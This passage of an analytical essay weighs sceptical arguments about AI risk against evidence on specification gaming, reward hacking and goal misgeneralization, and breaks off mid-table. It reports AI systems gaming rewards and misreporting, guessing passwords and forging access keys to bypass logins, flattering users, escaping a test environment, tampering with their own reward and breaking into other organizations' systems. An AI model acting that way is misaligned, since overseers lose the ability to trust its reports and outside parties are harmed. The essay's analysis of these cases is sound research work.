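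Ohm defends something close to that second attitude. He thinks the great merit of the phrase "normal technology" is that it puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will be unlike anything before it. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe but a worse one for deciding what to prepare for, because the evidence that would meet the burden may arrive together with the disaster, as the coronavirus showed.

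The 2026 post makes a different objection, that the risk from AI is more like nuclear war than the asteroid because it depends on "billions of deployment choices" that nobody has made yet. This has some force against Narayanan and Kapoor, since their thesis is that the harm depends on how people deploy AI. Their classification fits only the question of whether training tends to give machines hidden goals, which experiments can investigate. But their argument from adoption is about whether people will give such machines power, and no measurement taken today can settle that.

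### The guide and after

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt his reply "mostly talks past us". They did not respond to the Grok example. But they stated the safety argument more strongly than before, writing that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also separated it from their economic argument, so a reader could accept slow adoption and still doubt that control will be easy.

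In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so improving its design can't remove them. They conclude that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view. This is consistent, and it means that careless deployment would count against their view, but the long tasks AI agents can now complete don't. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

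Another of their concessions weakens the argument about trust. People adopted the internet gradually, as prices fell and connections improved, and learned to use it safely along the way. Companies now release new AI capabilities to everybody at once, and the guide says that this buffer "has been swept away". Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up real adoption only slightly, because habits and organizations still take years to change. But the buffer also meant that a fault could appear among a few users before it reached the rest.

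In May 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, discussed Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. Work on this scale is hard to supervise. Anyone can see that a robot sent on an errand has stolen some paperclips, but the owner of a new operating system can't see at a glance what the agents left insecure, and the quickest way to find out is to ask another AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends similar arrangements, with language models judging whether an action is safe, and simpler, more reliable systems overseeing stronger ones. Alexander and his colleagues would first want to know whether the AI doing the checking shared the owner's goals.

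## Telling this objection apart from other reasons for doubt

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about a thieving robot and Loosemore's argument about a nanny both answer the same paperclip story, but Loosemore's needs an AI that understands nearly everything, while theirs works even if the robot understands nothing. The table shows which of the four claims each version uses. "Not needed" means the argument works just as well if the claim is false.

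| | Understanding claim | Compliance claim | Builder claim | Testing claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore (2014) | Yes | Yes, with an argument from logic | As a fallback | In part: so unsound a machine would have failed earlier |
| Pinker (2018) | Yes | Yes, but assumed | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun (2019) | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, his main claim | In part: repairs in use, and later step-by-step trials |
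| Mitchell (2019) | Yes | Yes, with an argument from human minds | Only on stage in 2023 | No |
| Müller and Cannon (2021) | Not needed | No: the machine may drop its goal, but not necessarily for ours | No | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Not needed | Not needed | Only against a deceptive machine | Yes, their main claim |

Loosemore's argument depends mostly on the machine, while Narayanan and Kapoor's depends almost entirely on the people who build and buy machines. The shift wasn't steady, since Mitchell and then Müller and Cannon wrote after Pinker and said more than he did about how a machine's mind would work.

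Loosemore's argument relies on the machine's good sense, so it implies that a smarter machine is safer. LeCun's relies on engineers and testers, which makes a smarter machine more worrying, because it can find more gaps in its safeguards and hide more from the people checking it. Someone who switches from Loosemore's argument to LeCun's therefore has to stop assuming that more intelligence makes a machine safer.

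The standard reply, that the machine would understand us but not care, answers only the arguments of Loosemore, Pinker and Mitchell. Müller and Cannon hardly belong in the table, because they attack the same paperclip story as the others without claiming that the machine would obey.

### How published lists of sceptical arguments treat it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came closest to treating the objection as a separate one. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts 35 objections into six groups, and the technical group includes "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes", a plain statement of the understanding claim. He answers it in one sentence, saying that an AI could be a very powerful optimizer without sharing humanity's goals.

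Yampolskiy puts arguments about an AI's makers under other entries. LeCun's point about safeguards in the coffee robot appears in an entry on self-preservation. Another entry contains an argument by the blogger Alexander Kruel that combines several of the four claims. Kruel says that each new generation of AI has to be better than its rivals at understanding what humans mean, and at doing it, or it will fail in the laboratory or the market. In his argument, a machine complies because people have selected it for complying, so he doesn't need Loosemore's logic or Mitchell's theory of mind. Yampolskiy replies that an AI can be better than its rivals without being good, and points to the poor quality of most software. Another weakness is that a market rewards only the compliance customers can see.

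Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's longer survey under the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), no longer gave the objection its own entry. They group arguments by the mistake they think each one makes. In a section on "negative anthropocentricism", their name for treating certain qualities as exclusively human, they ask how a superintelligence could fail to understand what we want. They discuss Loosemore's argument and Pinker's passage about self-refuting scenarios in a different section, on people who wrongly call things impossible. They give the standard reply that knowing what we want can be different from doing it. They also answer Loosemore's claim that a machine carrying out the wrong goal well would be unstable, arguing that it would be extremely stable.

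The survey sorts sceptics' arguments by their mistakes, which assumes that all of them are mistaken. It is a useful index of what sceptics have said, but a poor guide to which of their arguments have merit.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take more care to be fair. They take three arguments from the media, write each out as numbered premises and test the premises one at a time. The misunderstanding objection isn't among the three. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete, but the omission is odd because their introduction quotes Mitchell telling *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". That is almost word for word the compliance claim.

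According to their Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine, from declining to build it to switching it off. They quote Pinker for the shortest version, his advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one". Pinker is the best-known proponent of the misunderstanding objection, but their paper cites him only for his view of what builders should do.

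According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the serious danger comes from human carelessness, greed and short-sightedness, so we should work on those and leave superintelligence alone. One of its examples is a system that does what people told it to do instead of what they should have told it to do. This is hard to reconcile with the builder claim, which assumes that people are too sensible to give a powerful machine a harmful goal. Sceptics use both arguments, but a reader who accepts one has a reason to doubt the other.

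AI researchers may also use the misunderstanding objection less than public intellectuals do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned the most prominent objections from 42 interviews with AI experts into nine statements and asked 111 experts whether they agreed. None of the nine is that a clever machine would know what we meant. This is weak evidence, since a list of nine leaves out many objections and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

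### Five claims that often travel with it

**AI has no drive to dominate.** LeCun and Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence by itself doesn't produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They say we link the two because we are primates, and our ancestors used intelligence to rise in the group. One of their examples is Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI never went through natural selection, they argue, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

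The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Many experts are unfamiliar with this argument. In Field's survey, 63 percent had either never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, although 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

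This claim and the misunderstanding objection respond to different stories about where a machine gets its harmful goal. The elephants are relevant to a machine that develops an ambition of its own, but not to one that people gave an ordinary job, such as making paperclips. LeCun and Zador also write that intelligence provides the means to a goal and never the goal itself. This creates the same difficulty for the misunderstanding objection as Pinker's remark that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

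Pinker also argues that intelligence does not bring unlimited power, in the same chapter as the misunderstanding objection, but he keeps the two arguments apart. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to certain problems. In his view, a machine would have to learn about the world one domain at a time, only as fast as events happen, and without human help it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". The writer Kevin Kelly adds that intelligence has no agreed measure, so nobody can say that it will grow exponentially.

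Adam Elkus illustrates the claim in his 2023 *New Atlantis* essay, "AI Can't Beat Stupid". Vladimir Putin had a state, an army and a secret service, but his plan to take Ukraine still failed, partly because his informants told him what he wanted to hear. American health agencies couldn't get the public to wear masks. Elkus asks why a scheming computer that has to work through people would find them any easier to manage. He concedes that these examples don't decisively refute the stories of takeover.

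Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to Kelly that the danger doesn't require an infinite scale of intelligence, only a machine well above us on a finite one. This is a fair answer to Kelly, but it does little to answer Elkus, who argues that being cleverer than people doesn't make them obey you.

This claim is about whether the machine could do the damage, while the misunderstanding objection is about whether it would. In Pinker's own example of a dam, the controller already operates the gates, so it could flood the town without accomplices or new processors. Limits on its power would therefore not protect the town, though they are a much better answer to the scenario in which an AI fills the galaxy with paperclips.

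One argument looks like a mixture of the two. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would see that it depended on us for electricity and chips, and would therefore preserve humanity. Here too the machine's intelligence keeps it from harming us, but it acts out of self-interest, regardless of what we meant. The protection would last only until machines could run the whole economy, which Richards and his co-authors think is a long way off.

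**Such machines are far off.** The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes LeCun as writing in October 2019, "We are arguing about the sex of angels". He meant that nobody yet had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous system with much intelligence. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

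Yampolskiy replies that making such a machine safe may take longer than building it, so a long wait is no reason to put off the safety work. Other sceptics have compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. The 2023 survey quotes a good answer, which is that we are already spending enormous sums on the journey, and that a fairer comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they will breathe. The claim has also become less plausible now that AI agents that act on their own for hours are ordinary products.

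If a superintelligent AI arrived next year, the claim that it is far off would be false, but the misunderstanding objection would be unaffected, because it is about what such a machine would do once it existed. Rapid progress may even strengthen the objection, since it tends to produce machines that understand us better.

**We could switch them off.** Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the classic version in 2016. If an AI set about exterminating us, he asked, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he had misuse by people in mind.)

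Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect people to try to turn it off and would prepare for it. It could keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that stopping it would also be a disaster. Yampolskiy argues that we can't simply turn off computer viruses either, even though they are very stupid. In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Academics averaged 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.29.

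Schmidt assumes that the machine has gone wrong, which the misunderstanding objection denies. So it helps to ask whether the speaker expects the machine to behave or expects to stop it when it doesn't. The off-switch argument is easier to confuse with the testing claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor's robot also gets switched off. But their robot is on a shopping errand, whereas Schmidt's computers are already trying to kill everyone.

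**Talk of extinction distracts from present harms.** The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that the story of AI as a threat to our existence was a diversion spread by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that attention has been diverted. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other current abuses but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data is a sensible priority for present harms but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

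If the paperclip story were true, the misunderstanding objection would be wrong, but Gebru's claim could still be true, because people can use a real danger to draw attention away from another one.

### One paragraph taken apart

In practice these claims arrive together. The following paragraph is invented, but it would not look out of place on an opinion page.

> Some clever people worry about a robot that turns the planet into paperclips. A machine able to do that would surely know we only wanted a few. It has no hormones, so why would it want to conquer anybody? It lives in a box and has no hands. No company would let it run a factory without testing it first, and if it misbehaved, someone would switch it off. In any case it is decades away, and meanwhile computers are refusing people loans because of their postcode.

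| What the columnist writes | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It would know we only wanted stationery | Understanding, with compliance unstated | A system that can describe its makers' wishes correctly and acts against them |
| It has no hormones | No drive to dominate | A system with an ordinary task that resists a shutdown |
| It has no hands | Limited power | Serious harm done entirely through a network |
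| No company would skip the trial | Testing | A faulty system that passed its trials and went on to important work |
| Someone would pull the plug | Off switch | A system that copies itself, or that nobody can afford to stop |
| It is decades away | Distance | Its arrival |
| Computers are refusing loans | Distraction | Evidence that concern about one danger doesn't reduce concern about the other |

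The sentence about stationery is the only one that makes the misunderstanding objection, and half of the argument is missing from it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, have a method for finding such gaps. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions, and to fill in whatever premises the speaker's reasoning required. In their notation a plus sign joins premises that work together, and an arrow points to what follows. The columnist's argument comes out like this, with the unstated premise in brackets:

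it knows we only wanted stationery + (it does what it knows we wanted) ⇒ it leaves the planet alone

People often leave out a premise when they argue. Of the 1,943 conclusions that Koçak and colleagues examined, 76 percent depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unstated. The compliance claim is an unstated claim of this kind. A critic who shows that machines often fail to understand us would be attacking the premise that the columnist stated, which is less open to doubt than the compliance claim.

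The claims also conflict, because the columnist describes a machine that is brilliant enough to see what we wanted and then describes it as helpless in a box. The columnist could reply that a machine is either smart enough to understand what we wanted or too weak to do any harm. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out a machine that understands what we wanted and does harm anyway, as well as one that is expert at a few dangerous things and poor at everything else.

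The remark about loans is a bigger problem for the columnist's argument, though it may well be a good reason to worry about present-day AI. The columnist says no company would hand important decisions to systems whose faults it had missed or put up with. If computers really are refusing people loans because of where they live, companies have already done that.

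## Do engineers build systems that pursue the wrong goal?

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun both rely on the builder claim, that people able to build a powerful AI would not give it a harmful goal or leave out safeguards. Evidence about this claim already exists, because engineers give AI systems objectives every day and some record what happens. Stuart Russell told LeCun in 2019 that companies choose bad objectives all the time, and gave social media firms that had maximized clicks as his main example. By then, other researchers had spent several years collecting more cases.

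### How a measure comes apart from a goal

Engineers can seldom write down exactly what they want in a form a computer can score, so they pick something measurable that usually rises and falls with it. Suppose a call centre wants to solve its customers' problems and trains a program to take the calls. Checking whether each problem was solved would be expensive, so the engineers reward the program for every call it finishes. Here are four ways the program might behave, with invented figures.

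| How the program handles calls | Calls finished per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at length | 4 | 4 |
| Keeps to the point | 6 | 6 |
| Also uses a script for common questions | 10 | 8 |
| Says hello and hangs up | 200 | 0 |

In the top three rows, the program that finishes more calls also solves more problems, so a manager who compared only those rows would conclude that the objective works. But a program trained to get the highest score will end up in the bottom row if it ever tries hanging up.

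Whether it tries depends on how widely it searches. If one in every 10,000 possible strategies is a loophole of this kind, an engineer who tries out 100 strategies by hand has only about a 1 percent chance of meeting one:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

A training run that tries 100,000 strategies has about one chance in 22,000 of missing every strategy that exploits the loophole. Training will then reinforce the loophole, because it scores far better than anything else. So careful engineers can check an objective, find nothing wrong and still get a program that hangs up on everybody.

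Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. If the objective is a training reward, they often call it reward hacking. The program in the example was given only the count of finished calls as its objective, so it has not misunderstood its instructions.

### The boat and the lists

The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained by reward to play a speedboat racing game called CoastRunners. The company's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the case. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

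The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

The game's designers, not OpenAI, created this score. It presumably worked well enough for them because people who play a racing game already want to win the race, whereas the agent was rewarded only for points. The post says that researchers must learn to specify goals that AI agents can't misinterpret, which is the sort of language that invites Pinker's objection. But a smarter agent would have circled the same lagoon, perhaps with fewer accidents.

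Researchers in digital evolution had been telling each other stories like this for decades. Their programs generate many candidate designs, score them with a formula and copy the best ones with random changes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recorded some of the stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* so that they wouldn't be forgotten. The organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand accounts, with the contributors as co-authors. Some accounts describe software bugs, and others describe designs that were better than anyone expected or that resembled something in nature. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

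That spring Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, put a master list online. She merged several existing collections and added a form through which anyone could submit a case. She kept only clear hacks, leaving out behaviour that was merely clumsy or surprising. The list began with 30 entries and had about 60 by April 2020, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented it to a wider audience. Krakovna found the length useful in argument, because people who hear of one case tend to reply that you could simply close that loophole, which is harder to say about fifty.

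Three cases from the digital evolution collection bear closely on what Pinker and LeCun say about engineers.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as they could, scoring each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the winners jumped, but a few were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then amended the objective, as LeCun recommends, and scored each creature by how far the block that started out lowest got from the ground. Some of the new winners scored nearly ten times better. Each had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole, and it kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. The amended objective was wrong too. Krcah discovered this by watching the creatures, since their high scores suggested that the change had worked.

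In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to stop the plane without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. The problem was hard, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This made Feldt suspicious, and he found a fault in his simulator. It stored forces as numbers of limited size, and when a force was too large to store, it recorded zero. The best-scoring software applied an enormous force that the simulator recorded as zero but that would have torn a real plane apart. An error that produced less impressive results might have been harder to spot.

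Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady and then began to rise, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the surviving programs had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying at all. When Ofria made the inputs random, programs that sped up only half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and speeds rose again. He succeeded by tracking speeds along each line of descent while the programs ran.

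These programs were much too simple to intend anything. Ofria's test deleted the ones that showed their speed and left the ones that didn't. Bostrom fears that a scheming superintelligence would behave well under test and differently afterwards, but a test can also produce this pattern in programs a few lines long.

### What a list of failures can prove

The lists refute the strongest form of the builder claim. The people in them were not stupid, and some were experts in what they were trying to measure. William Punch worked with physicists to search for new carbon structures, scoring each one with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The winning structure had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but gave up on the collaboration when the next winner broke a different law of physics.

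The lists don't show how often this happens, since nobody submits a project whose objective worked. Sixty cases would be a failure rate of 10 percent if they came out of 600 projects, but 0.01 percent if they came out of 600,000. The lists also omit most cases because, according to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat such a result as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the published paper.

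A less obvious form of selection affects the evidence for the testing claim, that people would find and fix a faulty system before trusting it with anything important. Nearly every story ends with a researcher noticing the fault, and usually with a repair, but this is weak support for the claim because a case can get onto a list only after somebody has noticed it. The lists omit objectives that are wrong in ways nobody has spotted, so they can't show how many there are.

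Almost all the cases also come from games and simulators, where a failure wastes a few days' work. Krakovna and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the real world has no simulator bugs to exploit. They reply that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. For example, the designers of a traffic-control system might never think about security holes in the routing software, and a clever enough system might find them. The argument is reasonable, but the traffic system is hypothetical.

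In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put language models in the same eight situations and counted how often they gamed the objective. In one situation, the model has to complete a set of tasks, including summarizing an article whose file turns out to be empty. The checking program only looks for an answer to every task in roughly the right format, and the model has this information. It counts as gaming if the model invents a summary and doesn't mention the missing file. Every leading model tested gamed the objective at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least.

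They also compared four openly available models with versions further trained by reward to reason at length. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent, so a model that had gamed 10 percent of its chances would have risen to between 13 and 27 percent. Across the models, the average increase was 43 percent in non-coding situations and 301 percent in coding, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding exercises. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw considerably reduced the gaming but did not end it.

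Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into every situation, so their rates describe how models behave when given a faulty objective, not how often developers leave faults in by accident. The best evidence on accidental faults comes from two companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

### A chatbot that flattered

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

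OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can be a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

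An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can combine to do this. Say a frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 6 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If users' opinions have a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4

flattering: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 7.0. The order flips at 0.4, so two adjustments that each add 0.1 to a weight of 0.25 could each pass a separate check but reverse the model's behaviour when combined.

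The update went through OpenAI's usual review. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time but had no test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

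The training had gone wrong by rewarding answers that people liked, and the user trial was unlikely to catch this because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's earlier and shorter account, says that OpenAI had given too much attention to short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

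As at Facebook, the engineers found and corrected the bad objective only after the system was in public use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe another testing gap that looks obvious afterwards. The developers of Google's Gemini image generator had apparently never tested it on historical figures.

### Faulty exercises for the strongest models

Developers now train leading language models partly on automatically marked exercises, which they call environments. Each environment contains a task and a rule for awarding the reward, so developers write a new objective every time they add one.

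Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described mistakes in some of its own training exercises. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, discusses exercises in which a model operates a computer through its screen. A few of them opened on a login page and didn't supply the password. A model could make progress only by getting in some other way, so the training rewarded guessing passwords such as "admin" and "admin123" and, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys to get past the login.

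Staff noticed this fairly early in the training run by reading records of what the model had done. They then tested it on exercises that didn't have the fault. Every Claude model in the test tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something worse in about a fifth of its runs. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use exercises. About half either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to do it, and the company withdrew those from future training until it could improve them.

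Anthropic tries to break new exercises before using them. It missed these faults partly because it had tested the exercises with older, less capable models, which couldn't find the loopholes the new model found. It also hadn't rechecked old exercises after improving its methods. Krakovna and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so that writing objectives correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

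Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the day before the system card, describes earlier problems with training. In February the company discarded three days of training on an earlier model after seeing signs of reward hacking. One of the faulty rewards was meant to encourage honesty, but the model had learned to earn it by adding many disclaimers. By spring the company was producing exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The later figure of about half covers only the computer-use exercises. Automatic monitors had also flagged some faulty exercises, but human reviewers dismissed those warnings as false alarms.

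These percentages measure how many exercises were faulty. The system card also estimates how often models were rewarded for cheating. In a large group of coding exercises, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of its attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for the earlier models. The rate is low and falling, but a model that made a million such attempts would still be rewarded for cheating about 600 times. The estimate includes only the cheating that another Claude model recognized when it reviewed the records, so it has a milder version of the blind spot in the lists.

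Anthropic's figures come closest to showing how often engineers give systems faulty objectives, but they come from one company, which had reasons both to look careful and to play down its mistakes. They suggest that competent engineers routinely write faulty objectives, at least when they write many of them in a hurry. They also show that people found and fixed many of the faults, though often after a model had already learned from them.

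### Ineffective or dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent that chases a faulty reward would be more ineffective than dangerous. The burning boat fits this description, since it never finished a race. They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably, which has held back companies trying to build agents for practical work. If they are right, buyers will reject most systems with faulty objectives before those systems can do much harm.

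The GPT-4o update is a difficult case for this argument because its fault, flattery, made it more appealing to people in the trial. A market removes systems that fail in ways customers notice, but customers may not notice this kind of failure, or may enjoy it.

An agent that is useless for its intended job can still be very good at raising its score, and the damage it can do depends on what it can reach. The boat was harmless because its lagoon contained only targets and other boats. A model that has learned to get past login pages is bad at the job its trainers intended, but it has a skill that is useful for breaking into computer systems.

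Anthropic tested how far this might go by training a model on 80 real exercises that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its closed environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment has clear limits, because Anthropic chose the exercises for their faults and another language model simulated the outside world. It shows what a careless developer might produce, but does not estimate how many developers are that careless.

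Outside the laboratory, the link to training is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their training exercises as one source of that summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic later investigated its own incidents and found no single root cause in the training. The agents were effective, though, and they did their damage without any goal beyond the exercise they had been given.

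After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to trigger an automatic pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. LeCun had taken safeguards of this kind for granted.

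## Does a system that understands what was meant act on it?

The call-centre program that hangs up on its customers has a bad objective, and its engineers could find the mistake by rereading their formula. People who worry about alignment now put more weight on a different failure, in which the formula is fine but training still produces a machine that pursues something else. That failure doesn't involve misunderstanding an order, so the question is whether a machine that knows what its designers wanted will do it. The compliance claim is that it will, and researchers have tested this on language models since 2025.

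### A goal that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow a modern AI system more than they build it. A training program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a network to improve the network's score. The engineers choose how to score the network, but they don't choose what goals it ends up with, and they can't read those goals from the numbers. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left us with a taste for sweetness. We then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy.

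They expect the same of a superintelligence. Its goals would be odd by-products of its training, and it would use up what we need to live on even though it knew its makers had hoped for something else.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still getting over the obstacles as well as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the training objective was correct but the system learned a different goal that happened to fit the training situations.

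Training couldn't prevent this because an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs right get the same reward on every training level. If the coin were worth 1 and lay off the usual route in one level in ten, the coin-seeking agent would get about 0.1 more per level on average, and training would favour it.

In a video game, this problem is easy to fix because researchers can put the coins in different places. The developer of a general-purpose system has to guess in advance which situations would distinguish the intended goal from similar ones, and people testing a dam controller have the same trouble with floods nobody imagined. Yann LeCun's remedy of correcting the objective wouldn't help here, because the reward for the coin was already right. It would have helped with OpenAI's speedboat, whose points were a poor measure of racing.

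Language models also develop preferences that their developers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, describes how ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned such creatures happened to score higher. The company then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. Unlike in the coin example, the reward itself was at fault.

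These cases show that a trained goal can differ from the intended one, but not how far apart the two usually are. The comparison with evolution is weaker on that point, because evolution has no foresight and cannot inspect its results, while engineers watch what they are producing and can start again. People who bred dogs for friendliness mostly got friendly dogs. A defender of the book can fairly answer that no breeder ever had to produce a dog much cleverer than himself, but then the dogs and the sweeteners are both poor guides to a superintelligence.

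### Is it still the paperclip story?

A sceptic may complain that the defenders have changed their argument. Steven Pinker and LeCun spent years answering a story in which people state a goal badly, as Nick Bostrom's programmers do. If the danger is now a goal that nobody stated, the defenders seem to have dropped the old story without admitting it was flawed.

Defenders answer that the paperclip story was never about a misread order. LessWrong's reference entry on the paperclip maximizer, which the site has renamed the "squiggle maximizer", gives Yudkowsky's account of what he meant. In his version, the makers gave the machine some other goal, but its internal workings settled on something that looks arbitrary to us, such as tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips.

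I think each side is partly right. None of the best-known versions depends on the machine misunderstanding its goal, and in Yudkowsky's 2006 smiley-face scenario the goal already came from a network that had learned from examples. But in Bostrom's paperclip story the programmers do choose the goal, and most readers met the argument in that form. So the defenders now attribute the bad goal to the training process rather than to the programmers' formula. Their answer to the compliance claim is still that a machine can know what we meant and pursue a different goal.

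The move helps the defenders against the builder claim. Pinker says nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, and he is surely right, but developers' good sense helps less if they don't get to choose the machine's goals. The move also makes the defenders' case harder to argue. It is easy to see what goes wrong with a dam controller whose only goal is the right water level, but nobody can say what goal a future training run will produce, so the defenders have to argue that most of the goals it might produce would be bad for us. If training turned out to give machines roughly the goals their developers wanted, the argument would be much weaker.

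### Cheating and knowing it

A system counts against the compliance claim only if it correctly understood what people wanted and then did something else. Cheating is easy to observe, but it is harder to establish what the system knew.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models that cheated on programming and AI research tasks. On some tasks, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that measured time, so the scoring program got a false result. When METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it said no.

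METR also changed the instructions on a task where the model cheated in 80 percent of attempts. Rogero reprints the results.

| Sentence added to the instructions | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
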